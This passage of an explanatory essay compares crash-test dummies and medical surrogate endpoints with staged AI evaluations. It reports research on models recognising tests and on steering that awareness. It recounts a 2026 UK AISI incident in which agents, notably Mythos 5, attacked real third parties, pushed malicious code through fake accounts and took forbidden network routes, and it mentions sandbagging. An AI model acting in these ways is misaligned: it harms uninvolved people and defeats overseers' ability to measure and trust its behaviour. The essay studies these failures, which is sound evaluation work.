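The experiment had the right basic design, because the team could read the sensors' outputs instead of inferring recognition from the brakes. But it included only one man, and five repetitions are too few to demonstrate equivalence within a narrow margin. The team also selected the best features from many, so those features need a fresh test. Carpenter and colleagues had no sensor data on real children, so they used their child mannequin only to demonstrate the equipment. In the summer of 2012, they also drove two of the cars around American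 cities and recorded encounters with pedestrians, mainly to find situations that could cause false alarms. Such recordings can also provide human data for replay.

Mixed reality is better suited to studying how people and cars respond to each other. In *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025), a real cyclist on a stationary bicycle and a real automated shuttle bus meet in a virtual street. The cyclist sees the bus, and the bus's camera receives pictures of the cyclist's gestures. To check the set-up, the researchers drove the bus through three manoeuvres in mixed reality and on a proving ground, then compared its paths. This tested whether the bus moves realistically, but didn't test whether its software recognises a rendered cyclist as it would a real one.

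*Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions* (2023) describes a similar arrangement for pedestrians. A volunteer walks in an empty area of 3 by 8 metres, and a simulator copies the movements to a digital figure that simulated cameras, radar and lidar can detect. Many virtual-reality studies leave out the sensors. According to *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), the virtual car can instead detect objects by ray casting, a geometric calculation that finds whatever lies ahead. Such studies can show whether people wait or cross, but not whether a car would recognise them.

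Human data will always be scarcer than dummy data, and a method from robotics makes good use of a small amount. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few that the researchers run both in simulation and in reality. Applied to dummies, the estimate would be

average for people ≈ average over all dummy runs + average of (person − dummy) over the paired runs

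Suppose a car recognises the dummy at 30 metres on average over 200 runs in varied places. In 20 of those places, chosen at random, it also approaches a person, and recognises the person 2 metres later than the dummy on average. The estimate for people is then 28 metres. This method corrects for a dummy that is too easy to recognise, so the dummy doesn't have to be perfect. The estimate is most precise when the results for people and dummies rise and fall together from place to place.

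### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long experience with a related problem. Waiting for patients to die or recover can take years, so trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that takes the place of the outcome that matters. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid one, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* gives as four conditions:

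- The treatment significantly improves the real outcome.
- It significantly improves the surrogate endpoint.
- The two are significantly correlated.
- Once the analysis accounts for the surrogate endpoint, the treatment has no remaining significant effect on the real outcome.

In car testing, the braking system is the treatment, the result with the dummy is the surrogate endpoint, and collisions with people are the real outcome. Prentice's last condition means that two cars with the same dummy score should be equally likely to hit someone in the same traffic, whatever sensors and software they use. A car tuned to the dummy would violate this condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A small trial can also appear to meet the condition only because it is too small to detect the treatment's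 remaining effect on the real outcome.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) revealed the best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had drugs that suppressed those beats. CAST tested whether suppressing them saved lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that, in the part of the trial that tested encainide and flecainide, 755 patients received one of the drugs and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped this part after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die and 3.6 times as likely to die of a disturbed heart rhythm.

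The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they could also trigger fatal rhythms, which the count of extra beats did not capture. The marker's correlation with the outcome was not enough to make it a good surrogate. Similarly, a software change could improve a car's results with the dummy but make the car worse at recognising people, for instance because the network comes to rely on a cue that only dummies have. Replaying recordings of people through the new software could reveal this harm, but repeating the dummy test would not.

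*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* also argues that doctors applied CAST's result too widely, to patients with kinds of heart disease the trial had not covered. Evidence that a dummy is equivalent to people likewise applies only to the people and conditions compared.

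## Proxy scenarios in evaluations of AI models

Evaluators of AI models, like a braking laboratory, want to find out whether a system would cause harm without letting it cause any. They therefore build proxy scenarios, staged situations that are meant to show what an AI system would do in real ones. In a typical scenario, a language model works at an invented company as an agent, a program that acts through tools such as email or a command line. When the agent opens a file or sends a message, a second model makes up the response. If the agent has a chance to sabotage the company's work and doesn't take it, the evaluator counts this as evidence about how it would behave at a real company.

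This inference depends on the same assumptions as the inference from a dummy to a pedestrian. The agent must respond to the invented company as it would to a real one, and real users must put the agent in similar situations. Developers can also train a model until it passes a particular set of scenarios, much as the barrel detector learned to find only a barrel.

### Where the comparison with dummies breaks down

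Evaluators have an easier job than dummy makers in one respect, because a model that reads only text receives the same signal from a copied email as from the original. A single message can therefore have perfect signal fidelity, but inconsistencies appear over a long session, when the simulator has to invent hundreds of files, dates and replies that fit together.

The main difference from testing with physical dummies is that an AI model can infer that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and act on that inference. A model may also react differently to a stand-in simply because its features differ from those of the real thing, as a braking system may with a dummy. Volkswagen's diesel software recognised emissions tests because engineers had programmed it to, but a language model can recognise a test from general knowledge.

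Even with better props, the situation itself can reveal that it is a test. Suppose one session in 10,000 is a test, and an agent finds evidence of a crime by its employer in one test in ten but in only one real session in 100,000. An agent that finds such evidence is then as likely to be in a test as in a real session, however well the evaluator forged the documents. Braking tests don't have this problem, since people cross roads all the time.

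A model's inference that it is in a test can distort the result in either direction. If the model concludes that someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than it would in real use, which gives evaluators false confidence. It may also do things it would otherwise avoid because it has concluded that the people and computers around it are simulated, and the test then raises a false alarm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measure these two beliefs separately and call the second simulation awareness.

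### How well models recognise a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by showing a model the transcript of a session and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. They summarise the answers with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It builds on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which had 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest scores among the nine models in that earlier study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues collected 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models. Scores ranged from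 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 can correctly flag about 80 percent of tests while wrongly flagging about 20 percent of real sessions. By the same bound that links dummies to people, a model whose behavior depended only on that flag could misbehave at most about 60 percentage points more often in real use than in tests. That gap is large, but a model that reached it would still misbehave in about one test out of five.

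These measurements depend on details that have little to do with awareness. All the models Li and colleagues compared rated sessions produced by Claude models as more like real use than sessions produced by other models, so a score depends partly on which models' transcripts the researchers collected. Scores also depend on how the question is worded, and using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some of them by up to 0.08. GPT-5.4 almost never classed transcripts from two work-like benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind the session, but nearly always did when asked about the session's origin. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain a practical task.

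Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, without questioning it, to see whether it distinguishes test prompts from real ones. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) was an early example. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models, and in all six the classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Such a classifier shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

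### Saying "this is a test" and acting on it

The number of times a model writes that a scenario looks like a test is a poor measure of whether the test is valid, although it is the easiest thing to count. A model can make such a remark and then do exactly what it would have done anyway, or change its behaviour without making one.

Li and colleagues collect several counts of how often models remark on being evaluated. In 2025, Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that don't write out their reasoning make them in under 1 percent of runs, but this reflects their style more than their ability to recognise a test. In simulated hacking tasks run by Järviniemi and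 colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, one that checks a model's conduct, in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time.

To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, an experimenter has to change the model's belief and keep the scenario the same. The simplest method is to add a sentence to the instructions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this with a model built to show awareness through a marker in its output instead of stating it. Telling the model that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and denying this nearly eliminated it. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, probably because a company can also test a model after releasing it. Evaluators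 who write "you are in deployment" into a scenario may therefore achieve less than they expect. But the researchers built this model to react to tests, so the results don't show how strongly ordinary models react.

Another method, activation steering, changes the model's internal state directly. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents the state at one layer, and *v* is a direction associated with "this is a test", the experimenter replaces *h* with *h* + *λv*. A positive *λ* strengthens the idea and a negative one weakens it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B in both directions. Suppressing test awareness left the model's rate of self-preserving choices nearly unchanged, while inducing it cut the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 percent.

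The two results are consistent if the model hardly treated the original test as a test. In that case, there was little awareness to suppress, and the measured rate was probably accurate for that model. But steering is imprecise, and the same direction may also make a model more cautious in general. The rate of self-preserving choices fell by 17 percentage points, while the share of outputs with phrases such as "being tested" rose only from 0.8 to 5.2 percent, so most of the change in behaviour must have occurred in runs where the model wrote nothing about a test.

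Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some misbehaviour in tests comes from a tendency to do what researchers seem to expect. Models trained to be more sycophantic became better at detecting signs of a test. In the open model GPT-OSS-20b, steering with features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. These results support a link between sycophancy and noticing tests, but they are weaker evidence that sycophancy causes the misbehaviour.

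### Scoring a scenario against real use

If recognizing a test changes how a model behaves, evaluators need to know how realistic their scenarios are. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this with a "realism win rate" in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They gave the tested model two transcripts, one from a staged audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the staged one half the time.

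The audits came from Petri, an open-source tool in which an "auditor" model invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of every tool call. To make the audits more realistic, the team had the auditor draft four versions of each move. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft twice, and the auditor revised it. The copy then picked the version that looked most like real use.

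| Tested model | Win rate, standard audit | Win rate, revised audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even the revised audits are far from 50 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and weaker model, judged the staged transcript more realistic 66 percent of the time before a similar revision and 83 percent after it. A scenario can evidently convince one model but not another, just as a dummy can suit one car's sensors but not another's.

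The method is somewhat circular, because copies of one model criticise the drafts, choose among them and judge the result. The process could remove the flaws that this model can point out when asked but leave others that still affect its behaviour. Car developers and dummy makers run a similar risk when they adjust their products to each other. Using a different model as the judge would be a useful check.

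The problem comes partly from the simulated environment and partly from the task. To separate the two, the team restaged 50 ordinary programming sessions, starting from the real user's first message, and compared each with the original. The task was now the same, but with either of the team's techniques alone, the best win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20 percent. Most of the remaining difference must have come from the simulator's responses.

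Making the scenarios more realistic also changed the results, which showed that a crude scenario can exaggerate one fault and hide another in the same set of tests. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. The revised audits were less blunt and included someone it could consult, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with that person instead. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the revised audits, because it refused harmful requests that were stated openly but went along with them when they were buried in routine work.

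Other researchers start from real sessions and stage only the ending. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes the transcript of a real session, lets the tested model continue it, and scores the continuation's realism against 30 other real sessions. Ten of those contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't mark a transcript as staged. Because some real sessions also look artificial, the paper scores the original session too and measures how much realism is lost in the continuation. Pedestrian tests have no good equivalent, because engineers can replay a recorded street scene only until the car brakes.

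### The July 2026 incident

Unlike a test dummy, a simulated scenario can come to involve real people during a test. In July 2026, a test of AI agents reached real people even though it was supposed to stay within a simulated network.

UK AISI was testing how well several models could break into computer networks by having each agent try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled to find out the most they can do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted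 outside the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. When they failed, it targeted an open-source software project whose maintainer had no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it continued even after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

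Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and AISI admitting that its own design choices had enabled it to some degree. Both statements are fair. An agent without internet access couldn't have reached the maintainer, but access alone doesn't explain the fake accounts.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 referred to the real people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were stand-ins in the exercise. In August, AISI was still unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

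If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. Long-running agents work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Another model simulated the tools this time, so nothing could reach the outside world. The team ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of information. In separate copies, it asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer.

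With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but the attack rate did not fall. With all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the true rate is at least 89 percent, with 95 percent confidence. When the researchers also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

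The instruction therefore had a large effect, while the facts had no detectable effect. A model's answer to a question about a situation seems to be poor evidence of what it will do in that situation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, even though human programmers commonly use them too.

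The replays have two limitations. Their tools were simulated, so a model that noticed this would have been right, whatever its summary said. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison for that reason. The replays also began when the plan was well advanced, so they don't show what Mythos 5 would have done with the same information from the start.

Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, five days before AISI reported its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers these and a fourth that the company found in August. In all four, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, but their instructions described a simulation without internet access, which at least gave them a reason to think that nothing was real.

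### The same attack in 100 invented settings

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July run was an isolated event, and gave eight models the chance to attack an unrelated third party. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
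|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

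Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 might well have gone further if the obstacles had been easier to overcome, so its zero is much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because most of its runs reached a length limit before finishing.

Another reason GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent is hard to interpret is that in 89 percent of its runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the tool results were fabricated. The model might behave better with real tools. However, it still broke the rules of the task, and a model can be wrong about what is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that such reasoning appeared in 0.76 percent of traffic from the company's internal use, where the work was real.

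### Harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

The hacking challenges are also proxies for an ability. Evaluators want to know whether a model could break into a real network, so they let it attack a practice one. For biology, they usually substitute safe laboratory work that needs similar skills, such as growing harmless cells or copying a harmless piece of DNA. They can compare volunteers who have a model's help with volunteers who don't, or give the model written questions about techniques and faulty experiments.

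A practice computer network can closely match a real one because it can run the same software as a company's network, and it is harmless because of where it runs. Laboratory tasks are made safe by using different material or leaving out certain steps, which may be the hardest ones. Suppose a safe task covers five steps of a dangerous process, and a volunteer with a model's help has an 80 percent chance of completing each. The volunteer has a 33 percent chance of finishing the safe task. If the full process has two more steps of the same difficulty and another with only a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of completing it is about 2 percent.

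These tests can also understate the risk. An expert may need help with only one step, and a test of novices who have to complete every step would miss that.

Evidence that laboratory substitutes track the ability of concern is mostly indirect, because nobody can responsibly have volunteers do the hazardous version for comparison. The condition that medical researchers set for a surrogate endpoint would, if applied here, require two models with the same score on the safe task to give the same amount of help with the dangerous one. A developer can break that link by removing hazardous material from the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. The model may then be just as good at the safe task but much less useful for the dangerous one. A score on a safe task is therefore best read as an estimate of general laboratory skill, which is necessary but not sufficient for misuse.

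Evaluators could get better evidence from a series of harmless tasks, each more like the dangerous one than the last. If models rank in the same order on all of them, it is more plausible that the order also holds for the dangerous task, which nobody can run. If the order changes from task to task, there is little reason to trust any of them as a proxy. Equivalence testing with a margin set in advance would suit this comparison.

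Substitute tasks can also fail because of setup errors. XenoSpectrum reports that a configuration error in some of AISI's challenges led the instructions to forbid use of the network needed for the intended solution. A model that obeyed would have failed however skilled it was, so the task rewarded breaking the rules. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs.

Whether a model recognizes a test also matters when the test measures ability. Li and colleagues point out that a model may deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging, or use its knowledge that the task is a test to cheat. Unless the model cheated, a success shows that it can do the task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it.

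### What a clean result is worth

Some researchers hold that staged tests reveal a model's real dispositions, or at least set a lower bound on the risk. The July incident offers rare evidence for this, because the same two models acted against real people and in simulation. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 internet-connected runs (21 percent). The remaining affected run must have been one of GPT-5.6 Sol's, which numbered 35 by XenoSpectrum's count (3 percent). In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Mythos 5 therefore had the higher rate in both settings, by a similar ratio. But AISI designed the simulated challenges after the incident, to resemble it, and counted a different outcome, so the agreement is not a successful forecast.

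The claim that test results give a lower bound holds for a model's abilities but is too strong for its dispositions. A run in which a model misbehaves shows only that it can, and it may misbehave less often in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to near zero. The staging presumably caused some of the original sabotage.

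Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning states that the setting is simulated. This seems right, since Mythos 5 gave the same explanation while targeting a real person.

The opposing view is that reassuring results are nearly worthless when the model recognises the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested. In the 100 challenges, the newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but suspected an alignment test far more often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful only because they recognised the test.

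Opus 5.5 attacked in none of the 300 runs. If it had recognised 80 percent of the challenges as tests and attacked in all the others, it would have attacked about 60 times. Recognition alone could therefore explain the whole improvement only if the model recognised nearly every challenge, or attacked only when it was almost certain that the setting was real. The second possibility is harder to exclude. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which describes staged sabotage tests of three earlier Claude models, reports no sabotage but cautions that a sophisticated model might act only when confident of success.

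Anthropic has the access needed to test the two explanations by running Opus 5.5 through the same 100 challenges while suppressing its internal signal for "this is a test". If attacks appeared, the clean result would have depended on the model recognizing the test. If none did, and a separate check confirmed that the suppression had worked, better training would be the more likely explanation. Braking engineers can't run a comparable experiment because they can't make a car's software process a dummy as if it were a person.
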